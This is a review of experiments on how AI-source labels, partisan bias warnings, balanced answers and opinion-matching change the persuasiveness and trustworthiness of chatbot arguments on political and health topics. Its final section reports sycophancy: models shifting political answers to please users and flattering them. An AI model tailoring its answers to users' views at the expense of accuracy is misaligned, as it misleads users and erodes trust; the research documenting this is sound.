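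## Telling readers that an argument comes from AI, or from a biased AI

When Meincke and colleagues told readers which ethical advice came from GPT-4, fewer preferred it. Rules on labelling AI-generated text, however, are partly about whether the text influences people. The European Union's AI Act requires such labels, and two American bills proposed something similar in 2023. One hope behind these rules is that people will read more critically once they know a machine wrote the text.

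### An AI label on a policy message

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested whether labeling AI-written messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive, in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. In 2024, they recruited 1,601 Americans through Prolific. Each participant rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read an AI-written message about it, and rated it again. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages by hand. They told one group that the message came from an "expert AI model" trained in US policy, told a second that it came from a human policy expert, and told a third nothing about the author.

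Support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose by 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human one, with a margin of error from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. It rose by 0.11 points more under the AI label than with no label. The labels also had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

Most readers believed the labels. In the AI-label group, 95% thought an AI had written the message, and in the human-label group, 89% thought a person had. Only 31% of the unlabelled group thought they were reading AI text. The AI label therefore tripled the share of readers who correctly thought an AI had written the message, but it had no visible effect on their opinion of the policy.

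The result does not rule out a modest effect. The researchers designed the experiment to detect a gap of 3 points between the AI and human labels, and a gap of up to 2.89 points, about 30% of the average rise in support, is within the margin of error. A labelling law would not require people to label their own writing, so the comparison with unlabelled text is more relevant to such a law. In that comparison, the largest loss within the margin of error is 1.73 points, or about 18% of the average rise.

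Gallegos and colleagues also chose their policies because few people discuss them and they do not divide the public along party lines: geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate), importing prescription drugs, paying college athletes, and making social media platforms liable for content. The choice makes sense, since a label can only weaken a message that would otherwise persuade people. But the study does not show how an AI label would affect arguments about abortion or gun control, where readers hold firm views and may care more about who is arguing. Calling the AI an "expert" may also have helped keep its messages persuasive, and a plainer or more sceptical label could have weakened them more. Older participants were an exception to the general pattern, since their support rose about 3 points less under the AI label than under the human one.

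On a website, everything else on the page would also draw attention away from a label. In a small initial study with 101 people, Geiger and Erdfelder found that participants were poor at remembering which content came from AI and which came from humans. Readers who forget a label within minutes can hardly use it to correct their opinions later.

### Why other studies find a penalty

Several studies have found that an AI label makes arguments seem less persuasive. In *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024) showed 199 British adults short arguments about health, finance and politics. GPT-4 wrote all of them, but the researchers attributed them to an AI, an AI trained on data from the field, an average UK citizen, or a professional such as a doctor or political analyst. Political arguments received an average rating of 55 out of 100 when attributed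 to the AI, 62 for the specially trained AI, 66 for the citizen and 73 for the analyst. The analyst's lead over both AI labels was statistically significant, but the citizen's lead over the ordinary AI narrowly missed significance.

These participants read a dialogue in which, for instance, Diane shows Robert a post recommending a stomach drug, and estimated how likely Robert was to take it. The ratings therefore record how people expect an AI label to affect someone else, not their own reactions. Teigen and colleagues had also invented the drug and their other topics so that nobody would have a prior opinion. Readers who know nothing about a subject have little to go on except the source, and it is sensible to trust a doctor over an anonymous AI-generated post about an unknown drug. Gallegos and colleagues, by contrast, asked about real policies and gave readers evidence to weigh.

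The choice of human source also matters. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises work by Karinshak and colleagues on pro-vaccination messages. People rated AI-written messages above real ones from the CDC, the US public health agency, when they did not know the sources, but preferred the CDC's when they did. As with Kwame Anthony Appiah's ethical advice, the reversal may be due as much to respect for the human source as to distrust of AI.

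Strong arguments may partly offset the persuasiveness a message loses when it is labeled as AI-generated. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an AI label made corrections of false health claims less persuasive, but strong arguments made up for part of the loss.

An AI label can weaken an argument's effect on attitudes as well as lower its ratings. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 debated it with a chatbot. Some knew that they were talking to an AI. The researchers told others that their partner was a person (a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker). The chatbot had the same instructions in both cases. Confidence in the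 theory fell by about 7 percentage points in the AI-label group and roughly 13 points in the human-label group, and rose by about 1 point in a control group.

The analysis may exaggerate this gap because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, a criterion that could not exclude anyone in the AI-label group. If suspicious people are also harder to persuade, removing them from only the human-label group would make the human label look more effective. The excluded people resembled the others in age, education and prior belief, but none of these measures suspicion. Similarly, when Gallegos and colleagues dropped participants who disbelieved their label, the human label's lead grew from 1.04 to 1.82 points, though it was still not statistically significant.

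An earlier study by Boissin and colleagues used nearly the same procedure for conspiracy theories in general and found no meaningful difference between the labels. Ballot and colleagues suggest that the results differ because health matters more to people personally and because the public may have grown warier of chatbots in the meantime, but they did not test either explanation.

Goel and her colleagues had participants discuss false or unsupported political beliefs with GPT-4o, telling each participant that it was ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson. The conversations weakened most of the beliefs tested, both Democratic and Republican, and 29% of participants moved from an inaccurate belief to a more accurate one. The expert label increased the change, but the ChatGPT label did not. Goel and her colleagues conclude that the content matters more than the supposed author.

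These studies suggest that an AI label reduces an argument's persuasiveness only slightly when readers have evidence to weigh, and more when the alternative source is a person they have particular reason to trust. None of them shows that the label removes most of an argument's influence.

### AI as the more neutral messenger

On a polarised question, readers may have particular reason to distrust a person on the other side. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, studied this case in four experiments with about 2,100 people. Each experiment used a single message that argued against the reader's view, and varied only the message's supposed source.

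Two of the experiments used an argument about universal healthcare. In one, readers rated the source as less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them when told it was ChatGPT than when told it was another participant. The other experiment found the same pattern when readers were told the human source was an expert on the subject. The largest gap was in persuasive intent, which readers rated at 6.54 for the expert and 5.26 for ChatGPT. They also rated the expert as more biased (5.06) than readers in the first experiment rated the ordinary participant (4.64). This comparison is loose because the samples were separate, but expertise may not make someone look impartial on a political question.

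The remaining experiments measured openness. Readers of an argument about vaccination were more receptive to it, and more willing to share it and look for more information, when they thought it came from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, rather than a social media influencer. Readers of an argument about gun control were more receptive when the source was PaLM 2, a Google language model, rather than an advocacy group. They also felt slightly warmer towards people on the other side (40.5 compared with 36.0 on a scale of feeling).

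In Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion*, Tormala attributes the result to perceived objectivity. People dismiss an opponent's argument because they assume the opponent is uninformed, biased and out to win, whereas they believe that an AI has no side and a great deal of information. In the vaccination experiment, differences in openness correlated with differences in those perceptions. But the researchers did not assign the perceptions at random, so something else about an influencer could also have put readers off.

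The human sources had obvious stakes, since an influencer earns money from attention and an advocacy group exists to advocate. Readers might have been just as receptive to a person with no obvious stake, such as a librarian, but Lu and colleagues did not test openness against such a source or against an unlabelled message. Readers can also be open to an argument without agreeing with it, and the researchers claim only preliminary evidence on attitude change. Openness can make judgment worse, as when a vaccine supporter becomes more receptive to a false claim about vaccines because they are told a chatbot made it. Tormala himself warns that their research does not consider whether the information is accurate.

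Ballot and colleagues' participants, by contrast, rated their partner as less neutral when they believed it was an AI than when they believed it was a student, a journalist or a social worker. They had just had a conversation in which their partner argued against them, whereas Lu and colleagues' participants had only read a message. In both studies, though, people responded better to the source they considered more neutral. Ballot and colleagues estimate that perceived neutrality accounts for about 3.9 points of the 5.9-point difference between their labels. However, they measured it after the conversation, so being persuaded may have led people to rate their partner as more neutral.

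If AI is persuasive because people see it as neutral, it should lose influence when they stop seeing it that way. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* makes this point about chatbots that try to calm heated discussions. Their neutrality helps only as long as users don't suspect that the chatbot is trying to win or that its designers have a political agenda.

### A warning that the AI is against your party

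DiGiuseppe and Robison tested that condition with 2,144 Americans from Prolific in December 2025 and January 2026. Participants first chose between pairs of statements on six economic topics. One statement in each pair was what the researchers call a misconception, such as the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves, and the other was the consensus view among academic economists. Participants then rated their agreement with their chosen statement from 0 to 4. Of everyone the researchers recruited, 93% agreed at least moderately with one or more of the misconceptions. These people each discussed one of their misconceptions with GPT-4.1, for three messages on each side, and then answered the question again. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence.

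All the participants knew that they would be talking to ChatGPT, but the screen they saw just before the conversation varied by group. One group saw a blank waiting screen. Another read a general notice that no AI system is perfectly neutral, that companies try to reduce bias, and that ChatGPT's answers are not definitive on contested issues. The other two groups read that ChatGPT leaned towards the party they opposed.

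*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), the preprint of the study, gives the warnings in full. Republicans read that the training data included large amounts of left-leaning material from mainstream media, universities and progressive websites. Democrats read the same about right-leaning material from cable news, conservative websites and the social network X. The strong version was more definite and added facts about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw a photo of him with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photo of him with Trump. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only facts and real photographs, but selected them to suggest opposite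 political biases to the two groups.

| Screen before the conversation | Average change in agreement with the misconception (0 to 4 scale) | Loss of persuasion compared with the blank screen |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | −1.20 | |
| General notice about AI bias | about −1.17 | about 2%, indistinguishable from zero |
| Mild warning of bias against one's party | −0.93 | 23% |
| Strong warning of bias against one's party | −0.86 | 28% |

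The figure of 28% is the difference between the first and last rows as a share of the first:

(1.20 − 0.86) ÷ 1.20 = 0.28

After the strong warning, the conversation still changed people's views nearly three-quarters as much as it did without a warning. The margin of error for this reduction runs from 16% to 40%.

The percentage is less certain than the 0.34-point difference it is based on. Every group had a conversation with the model, so the study does not show how much agreement would have fallen without one. It would probably have fallen somewhat, because the researchers chose people who agreed with a statement on one occasion, and a few of them would have answered less firmly the next time anyway. If this accounted for 0.20 points in every group, the conversation itself would have moved people by 1.00 point without a warning and 0.66 points after the strong one, so the strong warning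 would have reduced the effect by 34%.

The strong warning also made complete changes of mind less common. Among people who had strongly agreed with the misconception beforehand, 34.4% of those who saw the blank screen ended up either not agreeing with it at all or siding with the economists, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strong warning.

People who read the strong warning also found the model's arguments less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations, and said they were less likely to use ChatGPT again to challenge their opinions, by 0.20. But this short warning about one product lowered their general trust in chatbots by only 0.10, at least within a single session. DiGiuseppe and Robison told participants at the end that research on the nature and direction of AI bias was still inconclusive.

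The warning seems to have worked on both Republicans and Democrats. Republicans who weren't warned were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against them, but among people who were warned, the two parties were about equally likely to think so. The warning reduced persuasion somewhat more among Democrats, but the study was too small to establish a difference between the parties.

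### What warned people did in the conversation

A warning could weaken an argument in several ways. People might stop paying attention because they think a biased source isn't worth the effort, keep reading but dismiss the evidence, or argue back. DiGiuseppe and Robison looked for signs of each in the conversations.

The researchers measured effort by the number of words people wrote. Argumentativeness was harder to measure, because two readers may disagree about whether a reply deserves 3 or 4 out of 5. It is easier to say which of two replies is more argumentative, so the researchers gave another model, GPT-5-mini, two conversations at a time and asked which human was more argumentative. They defined being argumentative as challenging or disputing what the chatbot wrote, demanding justification, pushing back or making counterarguments. They paired each of the 2,010 usable conversations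 at random with 30 others, for about 60,000 comparisons, and repeated the process for dismissiveness.

A Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of matches, then turns the comparisons into a score for each person. If two people have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that the first one counts as more argumentative is

e^*a* ÷ (e^*a* + e^*b*)

This probability is 50% when the two people's scores are equal, and about 73% for a person whose score is one point higher than the other's. The scores are the ones that best fit all the comparisons, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. Because each score is uncertain, DiGiuseppe and Robison repeated their analysis with ten different sets of plausible scores and combined the results.

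People who had read the strong warning wrote more and argued more than those who had seen the blank screen. There was little sign that they were more dismissive, although the researchers consider that measure less reliable because few people in any group were dismissive. So people who heard that the AI was against their party put more effort into the conversation and were less persuaded by it.

This need not mean that arguing protected them. The researchers randomly assigned the warnings, but not the arguing. People who find a case unconvincing will naturally object to it, so their objections may result from resistance rather than cause it. Little and Nunnari found that having to argue for a side draws people towards it, which makes a causal effect more plausible, but their task involved no chatbot.

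### Partisan resistance or sensible caution

DiGiuseppe and Robison think the transcripts fit motivated reasoning best, and the students in Taber and Lodge's experiments argued back in much the same way. But the definition of argumentativeness includes demanding justification, which a careful reader ought to do when told that a source may be slanted. Someone can get a high score for argumentativeness by asking for the evidence on rent control or by telling the chatbot that it is repeating liberal propaganda.

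Some of the other results look more like caution than partisan anger. The mild warning, which mentioned only training data, had almost as large an effect as the strong one, which included photographs and donations. If dislike of the other party drove the effect, the picture of Altman beside Pelosi or Trump should arguably have added more. The researchers also didn't find a larger effect among strong partisans or among people with the most hostile feelings towards the other party. These comparisons involve small groups and could have missed a real difference, but they don't support the idea that party loyalty caused most of the effect.

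People also had better reason to be cautious than they knew. The researchers had instructed the model to choose its arguments, tone and style for maximum effect, but revealed this only at the end. Anyone who treated ChatGPT as an advocate was right about its role in that conversation, even if the warning had given them the wrong reason for doing so.

The direction of the argument offers a partial test of the two explanations, although DiGiuseppe and Robison do not use it as one. One case is a Democrat who believes that tax cuts pay for themselves, a claim the researchers count as contrary to her party's position. She reads that ChatGPT leans right, and then reads its argument that tax cuts lose money. She would expect a right-leaning source to argue the opposite, so the warning should make the argument more credible to her, just as people tend to believe a company that admits a fault in its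 own product. The same goes for a Republican who supports rent control, learns that ChatGPT leans left, and then reads its argument against rent control.

DiGiuseppe and Robison report that the warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the misconception fitted the person's party. This may mean that people were resisting a source they had come to see as an opponent rather than correcting for its slant, which would be much closer to motivated reasoning. The evidence is weak, though, because the subgroups were smaller than the full sample and some people may not have known which party the economists' view favoured. The sorting of topics by party is also debatable. The researchers treated Republicans who think trade deficits are harmful as departing from their party, although Trump has made that view central to his politics.

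As in the police patrol example, we can't tell from the change in opinion alone which of the two explanations is right. Most likely, people made a defensible allowance for bias, and some went further than the warning justified. But Republicans and Democrats read opposite warnings about the same model, which cannot lean both left and right overall. At least one party was therefore adjusting in the wrong direction, even if its members reasoned well from what they had read.

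### Misconceptions according to economists

Making a chatbot less persuasive is a bad outcome only if the chatbot was right. DiGiuseppe and Robison used the consensus of academic economists as their standard and relied on GPT-4.1 to identify that consensus on each topic. This is a reasonable test of accuracy for some of the six statements, because they concern effects that economists have studied, such as whether rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing, or whether each job an immigrant takes leaves one fewer for a US citizen. If a warning discouraged people from revising their beliefs on these topics, it probably left them with less accurate beliefs than they would otherwise have had.

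Other statements mix facts with values. One is that the federal government should cut spending when it faces financial difficulties, as a household must. The alternative, as worded in the preprint, is that deficits are a tool for managing the economy and "not necessarily a problem". People can understand how deficits work and still think a government should not leave debts to its successors.

The pair on buying American goods has a similar difficulty. The supposed misconception is that buying them keeps jobs in the country, strengthens American businesses and makes the country wealthier. The economists' statement addresses only the claim about wealth, on the grounds that people who pay more get fewer goods for their money. Someone who would gladly pay more to keep a factory town alive may choose the first statement because it mentions jobs. If GPT-4.1 talks her out of it, she may have learned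 something about prices, or she may have given up a priority that no economist could prove wrong. Both count as correcting a misconception on the 0 to 4 scale.

This matters for contested value questions, which have no expert consensus for a chatbot to cite. DiGiuseppe and Robison expect their result to carry over to other political topics because the warning affects the user rather than the argument. That is plausible, and the effect might be larger where there is less evidence to outweigh suspicion. But the effect would deserve a different judgment, because resisting a one-sided AI argument about abortion after a warning of bias is not in itself a mistake.

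### Which source cues matter

Gallegos and colleagues found no detectable effect of an AI label, while DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a strong warning of partisan bias removed about a quarter of an AI's persuasive effect. The experiments also differed in almost every other way. Gallegos and colleagues had people read a message about a policy they had seldom thought about. DiGiuseppe and Robison ran their experiment at least a year later and had people defend one of their own beliefs in conversation. The statistical ranges also overlap slightly, since the label could have reduced the persuasive effect by up to 18% and the warning by as little as 16%.

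The comparison between the general notice and the partisan warnings is better evidence because it comes from a single experiment, in which everyone talked to the same model about the same topics. People who read that AI systems can be biased changed their minds about as much as people who read nothing. Those who read that this AI was biased against their own party changed their minds less, and even the mild warning differed reliably from the general notice. The notice was gentler and included some reassurance about what companies do to reduce bias, which may explain part of the gap. Still, telling people that an AI favours the other side seems to reduce its influence a good deal more than telling them it is fallible.

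Party labels alone do not have the same effect. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* describes an experiment in which 3,231 people in Britain and the United States were given a counterargument on the issue most important to them. Whether it came from a supporter of their own party or another did not significantly affect their openness to other views. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite further studies in which policy information persuaded people just as well when party leaders opposed it. By contrast, they also describe an experiment by Kim on the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance reform, in which the effect of information fell from 6 percentage points to 3 when people's party loyalties were stirred up and the information was delivered rudely.

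Most of these results would make sense if a source cue matters when it changes how much readers trust the source on the question at hand. Readers can already tell which side an argument is on, so learning that an opponent wrote it adds little. A warning of bias adds more when readers had assumed the source was neutral, as many had. Without a warning, most of DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. On this account, learning that an AI wrote an argument rarely changes the trust of readers who have the evidence in front of them, but a warning that the AI is biased against people like them does. The warning has this effect on members of both parties, even though each party is told that the same AI is biased against it.

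## AI answers on twenty divisive issues, rated by both sides

Warning people that a chatbot has a partisan bias makes it less persuasive, partly because many had assumed it was neutral. But a neutral answer is hard to define on a contested value question, because there is no correct answer for it to match. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer as neutral if both sides approve of it equally and no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. To test this definition, the researchers had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration, and published the ratings as a dataset called PARETO.

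### Maximum equal approval

The definition needs two numbers for each answer: the average approval it gets from each side, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a chatbot could give three different answers to the question about police patrols, and supporters and opponents of the patrols rated them all. These scores are invented:

| Answer | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
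| A: argues for the patrols | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B: sets out the case for each side | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| C: declines to discuss the matter | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

The first step is to discard any answer that another one beats with both sides. C drops out because both groups prefer B. A survives, since supporters like it best. The surviving answers form what economists call a Pareto frontier, a set of options among which one party can gain only if the other loses. The second step is to choose the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap:

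maximum equal approval = the answer on the frontier with the smallest |supporters' approval − opponents' approval|

In this example, the neutral answer is B. Both sides rate C the same, but only because they dislike it equally, so equal ratings alone would be a poor definition of neutrality.

If the possible wordings vary continuously, exactly one point on the frontier gets equal approval from both sides. In practice, researchers can only find the best of the answers they tested.

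The rule can also reject an answer with higher average approval. If a fourth answer scored 0.76 with supporters and 0.61 with opponents, the rule would still choose B, although the fourth answer pleases supporters much more and opponents hardly less. Stray and colleagues accept this tradeoff because they think neutrality is meant to keep the trust of both sides, a view they take from research on mediation. They also appeal to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that people should choose rules without knowing their own place in society. Someone behind the veil might choose B to protect the less satisfied side, or the fourth answer to get the highest average approval.

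### Twenty issues and 1,600 answers

The researchers picked issues that depend on values. For example, they asked whether to tax carbon emissions, not whether the climate is changing. For each issue, they used a standard survey question to sort participants into two sides. The same person could be on the liberal side on guns and the conservative side on the death penalty, and most participants gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers.

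The researchers then collected ten questions per issue, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts. Two were neutral, four leaned towards a policy and four leaned against it. Half of the leaning questions were strongly worded. One of the milder ones was why affirmative action isn't racist.

Each question had eight answers of about 150 words each. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side and a balanced answer that presented both sides' cases without choosing between them. For the balanced answer, it shortened its two one-sided arguments to paragraphs of equal length, then added an opening that addressed the question and a closing on the trade-offs. Each side came first in half of the balanced answers.

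The participants came from Prolific, and 45% had earlier described themselves as conservative, 15% as moderate and 40% as liberal. Each read one answer on each of four issues, without knowing which model had written it or what instructions the model had received. They then rated their agreement with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted the ratings to scores from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement), with 0.5 for a neutral reply.

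This design gives about 186 ratings for each kind of answer on each issue, but only about 19 for each text, so the results are much better evidence about balanced answers in general than about any particular balanced answer.

### What both sides approved of

| Kind of answer | Average approval, conservative side | Average approval, liberal side | Issues on which it had maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
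| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |

On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers reached 0.70 with both sides on school vouchers and on legal protection for hate speech, but scored lower on abortion and healthcare. Balanced answers did best overall. They had the maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, and the two sides' ratings of them differed by less than 5 percentage points on average. Grok's default answers divided the sides just as little on average, but on 19 of the 20 issues some other answer scored higher with both sides.

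Stray and colleagues describe these as high rates of approval, which is a little generous. A score of 0.60 is closer to "neither agree nor disagree" than to "agree", and even the balanced answers averaged slightly less than "agree". Balanced answers stand out because so few people hated them. Only 4% of their ratings were very low across all seven statements, compared with 14% for one-sided arguments.

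People like balanced answers, but they like answers that take their side even more. On average, approval was 0.06 lower for a balanced answer than for a one-sided argument that matched the rater's view, falling from 0.74 to 0.68 among conservatives and from 0.75 to 0.69 among liberals. The researchers think this drop is small enough for partisans to accept a balanced chatbot. But an argument for the opposite side lowered approval by only 0.27 in each group, so the drop for a balanced answer was more than a fifth of the drop for an opposing one.

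Approval also fell much more on some issues, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. The researchers attribute these drops to people who objected to including the other side at all. One participant complained about a balanced answer on school vouchers: "There are not two sides of this coin".

### Default answers and loaded questions

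Liberals rated the default answers of four of the five models higher than conservatives did, by margins ranging from 0.06 for Claude to 0.12 for GPT. Conservatives rated GPT's balanced answers almost as highly as liberals did, which they would not have done if they simply distrusted AI. The cause is probably something in the default answers, such as the conclusion, the framing or the choice of points.

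The pattern varied by issue. Most default answers pleased conservatives more on school vouchers and hate speech. Grok's default answers pleased liberals more on abortion but conservatives more on deportation. Companies have since released new models, which may lean differently.

Answers to emotionally or politically charged questions got lower approval than answers to neutral ones, especially among the default answers. A loaded question forces a model to accept the premise, challenge it or ignore it, and each choice is likely to annoy someone. When participants disliked a default answer, they complained in about a quarter of their comments that it ignored or dismissed the asker's perspective.

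However, the survey told participants to imagine that an AI had given the response to someone else's question, so some may have been reacting to the question. Some of the questions are also poorly suited to a two-sided format. One asks whether immigration officers can arrest a neighbour who slammed his door and was speaking Spanish. The person asking needs to know the law, and a paragraph on each side of the mass deportation debate would hardly help.

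### What approval measures

Participants' ratings of approval, fairness, bias, trust and the other qualities rose and fell together. Stray and colleagues conclude that the statements measure a single underlying attitude, which they call "ideologically-motivated approval". They cite earlier research on news, in which readers' ratings of accuracy, fairness and completeness also moved together, even though these are different qualities.

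The survey's format may have contributed, because people who rate one text on a list of similar statements, all on the same screen, may form a general impression and apply it to every item. "This AI response is biased against my view" fitted the pattern least, and it was the only statement on which agreement counted against the answer. The researchers attribute its weaker correlation with the others to the extra effort of answering a reversed question, but people ticking the same column for every statement would also weaken it.

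People rated an argument for their own side about as fair as a balanced answer, with a difference of 2% or less. Yet the researchers had told GPT-5.4 to state the one-sided arguments as facts and not to attribute them to supporters. By most ordinary standards, an answer that also gives the other side's case is fairer. Some participants may have understood "fair" to mean "reasonable". Others may have overlooked one-sidedness that suited them, much as the Stanford students in 1979 rated the study they agreed with as better conducted.

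Some people saw bias in the balanced answers too. GPT-5-mini sorted the comments on disliked answers by complaint, and 45% of the comments on disliked balanced answers called them one-sided or incomplete. This fits the hostile media effect, in which people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them. But the 45% comes only from the small minority who disliked a balanced answer, and some of them may have been right that it made a weak case for their side.

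Approval reflects how good people thought the argument was, as well as their agreement and trust. The study did not measure whether any answer changed people's minds.

### Whether an answer both sides like is a good one

Stray and colleagues acknowledge that approval is not the same as truth, but they expect maximum equal approval to make models more accurate, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. They leave this prediction for others to test.

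Each side seems most likely to object to false claims that hurt it and that its members can recognise as false. If a balanced answer about patrols claimed that police stops never involve innocent people, opponents of patrols would object. But neither side would have reason to object to an invented crime statistic that sounds right to both. The comments suggest that people seldom liked balanced answers for their evidence. Among people who liked a default answer, 24% praised its accuracy and 10% its supporting evidence. For balanced answers, the figures were 13% and 3%. A balanced answer has only a short paragraph for each side, which leaves little room for evidence.

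Presenting both sides has a clearer advantage when an argument leaves out a value premise, as the invented answer about patrols did. A paragraph giving the opponents' case would probably mention the harm of searching innocent people, so the reader would at least know to weigh it.

The researchers argue that a neutral AI should not avoid persuasion altogether, because it would have to hide the most informative facts and because better arguments ought to persuade. But two paragraphs of equal length can make a strong case and a weak one look alike. Neither paragraph has to answer the other, whereas the two sides in an AI debate do. Both sides might approve of an answer because its two arguments are good, or because they are familiar and flatter their supporters.

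### When the model shares the user's opinion

In PARETO, people preferred arguments for their own side, but the study could not show whether they also trusted a model that seemed to think as they did. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, tested more directly whether people trust a model that seems similar to them. They recruited a representative sample of 1,000 British adults on Prolific to discuss one of five topics with a version of GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The topics included higher taxes on the rich, quotas for women in leadership and limits on free speech to prevent hate speech. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the proposal and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert.

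The more strongly participants supported a proposal beforehand, the more they trusted the model that argued for it (a correlation of 0.29) and the less they trusted the one that argued against it (−0.24). Their other ratings, of competence, warmth and persuasiveness, followed the same pattern. These correlations are modest, and some of the effect is reasonable, since people who think a conclusion is right have some reason to think better of a source that reaches it.

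Sharing a personality with the model did not increase trust. Introverts and extroverts trusted the extroverted model equally, but introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did. Eder and colleagues suggest that two reserved partners may struggle to keep a conversation going.

People rated the model that agreed with them as more persuasive, but they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. Only 3% had already reached the end of the scale, so a lack of room to move explains little of this difference. But the study had no control group that answered twice without a conversation. Someone who gives an unusually critical answer the first time will tend to give a milder one the second time, which looks like movement towards a model that argued for the proposal. This drift would produce part of the difference between agreeing and disagreeing models even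 if nobody had been persuaded. The researchers assigned the models' sides at random, so drift cannot easily explain the average shift of about 0.2 points on a five-point scale towards the side the model argued.

### Verdicts that match the user's morals

People can also like or dislike an AI because of how it judges someone else's conduct. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025) reports three experiments with 804 English-speaking adults from Prolific. Participants were told about an AI that looks for unusual patterns in decisions by judges and bank managers. In one story, it finds that a manager is unusually likely to reject mortgage applications from same-sex couples, which fits liberal concerns. In another, it finds that a judge rules against companies unusually often in pollution cases, which fits conservative concerns.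 Participants said how much they trusted the AI, whether it was fair, and whether the manager or judge should face consequences.

In all three experiments, people were more willing to act on a finding that matched their politics. In the third, strong supporters of gay rights or environmental protection were especially reluctant to suspend someone based on a finding that went against their cause. The effect on trust was less consistent. It did not appear clearly in the first experiment, but it appeared in the second, and in the third for gay rights but not for the environment. In the third experiment, people's general attitude to AI predicted their trust at least as well as whether the finding matched their beliefs.

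This difference makes sense because people can agree that a pattern exists without condemning it. An environmentalist can accept the AI's count of the judge's rulings and still think the judge was right. Her refusal to suspend him would then reflect her values rather than distrust of the AI. Liu and Moore caution that preferring verdicts that match one's beliefs is not necessarily biased. Most of their participants leaned left, which limits what the experiments show about conservatives. The AI in the stories was also a simple pattern detector that produced no arguments, so the results may not apply to a chatbot that gives arguments for its verdicts.

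### When the message sounds like the reader's party

*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model persuades people better by writing in the language of their party. GPT-4 wrote messages as a Democrat or a Republican would, using the party's beliefs and manner of speech without naming the party. The messages argued for or against the claims that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. The 4,955 American participants, divided evenly between the parties, each read one message on each issue.

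Overall, messages in the language of the reader's own party were not significantly more persuasive than messages in the other party's language. The difference was 1.7 points out of 100 for messages that supported a statement and 0.6 points for messages that opposed one. Two of the six positions were exceptions. Matching language added 4.3 points to the argument that elections are rigged and 3.7 points to the argument against vaccine mandates. Both are positions of the American right, but so is support for deportations, where matching language made no detectable difference.

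GPT-4 may not have imitated the parties closely enough. Participants correctly identified the party it was imitating only 46% of the time, and people are unlikely to trust a source for being similar to them if they don't notice the similarity. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the model misrepresented partisans' views on some issues or reduced them to stereotypes. A newer model might do better. But even when it wasn't imitating a party, GPT-4 wrote more persuasive messages than professional political consultants did, by 3.0 points for messages that supported a statement and 2.4 points for those that opposed one.

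By contrast, warning readers that ChatGPT favoured the other party reduced its persuasive effect by about a quarter. Readers may react more to clear evidence that a source is against them than to a hint that it is one of them. But this comparison is rough, because the warning was explicit and the imitation was easy to miss.

### Models that adapt to the user

In these experiments, the researchers fixed the model's side in advance. An everyday chatbot can instead match its answers to its user's views. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues gave models short biographies of imaginary users, some liberal and some conservative. Larger models were more likely to give the political answers the imaginary user would prefer. Sharma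 and colleagues later found that leading models praised users and shifted their stance to match them.

OpenAI withdrew a public update to GPT-4o after finding that the model had become too flattering and agreeable. Eder and colleagues trace the problem to training on human feedback, which rewards models for answers that people like, including answers that agree with their views.

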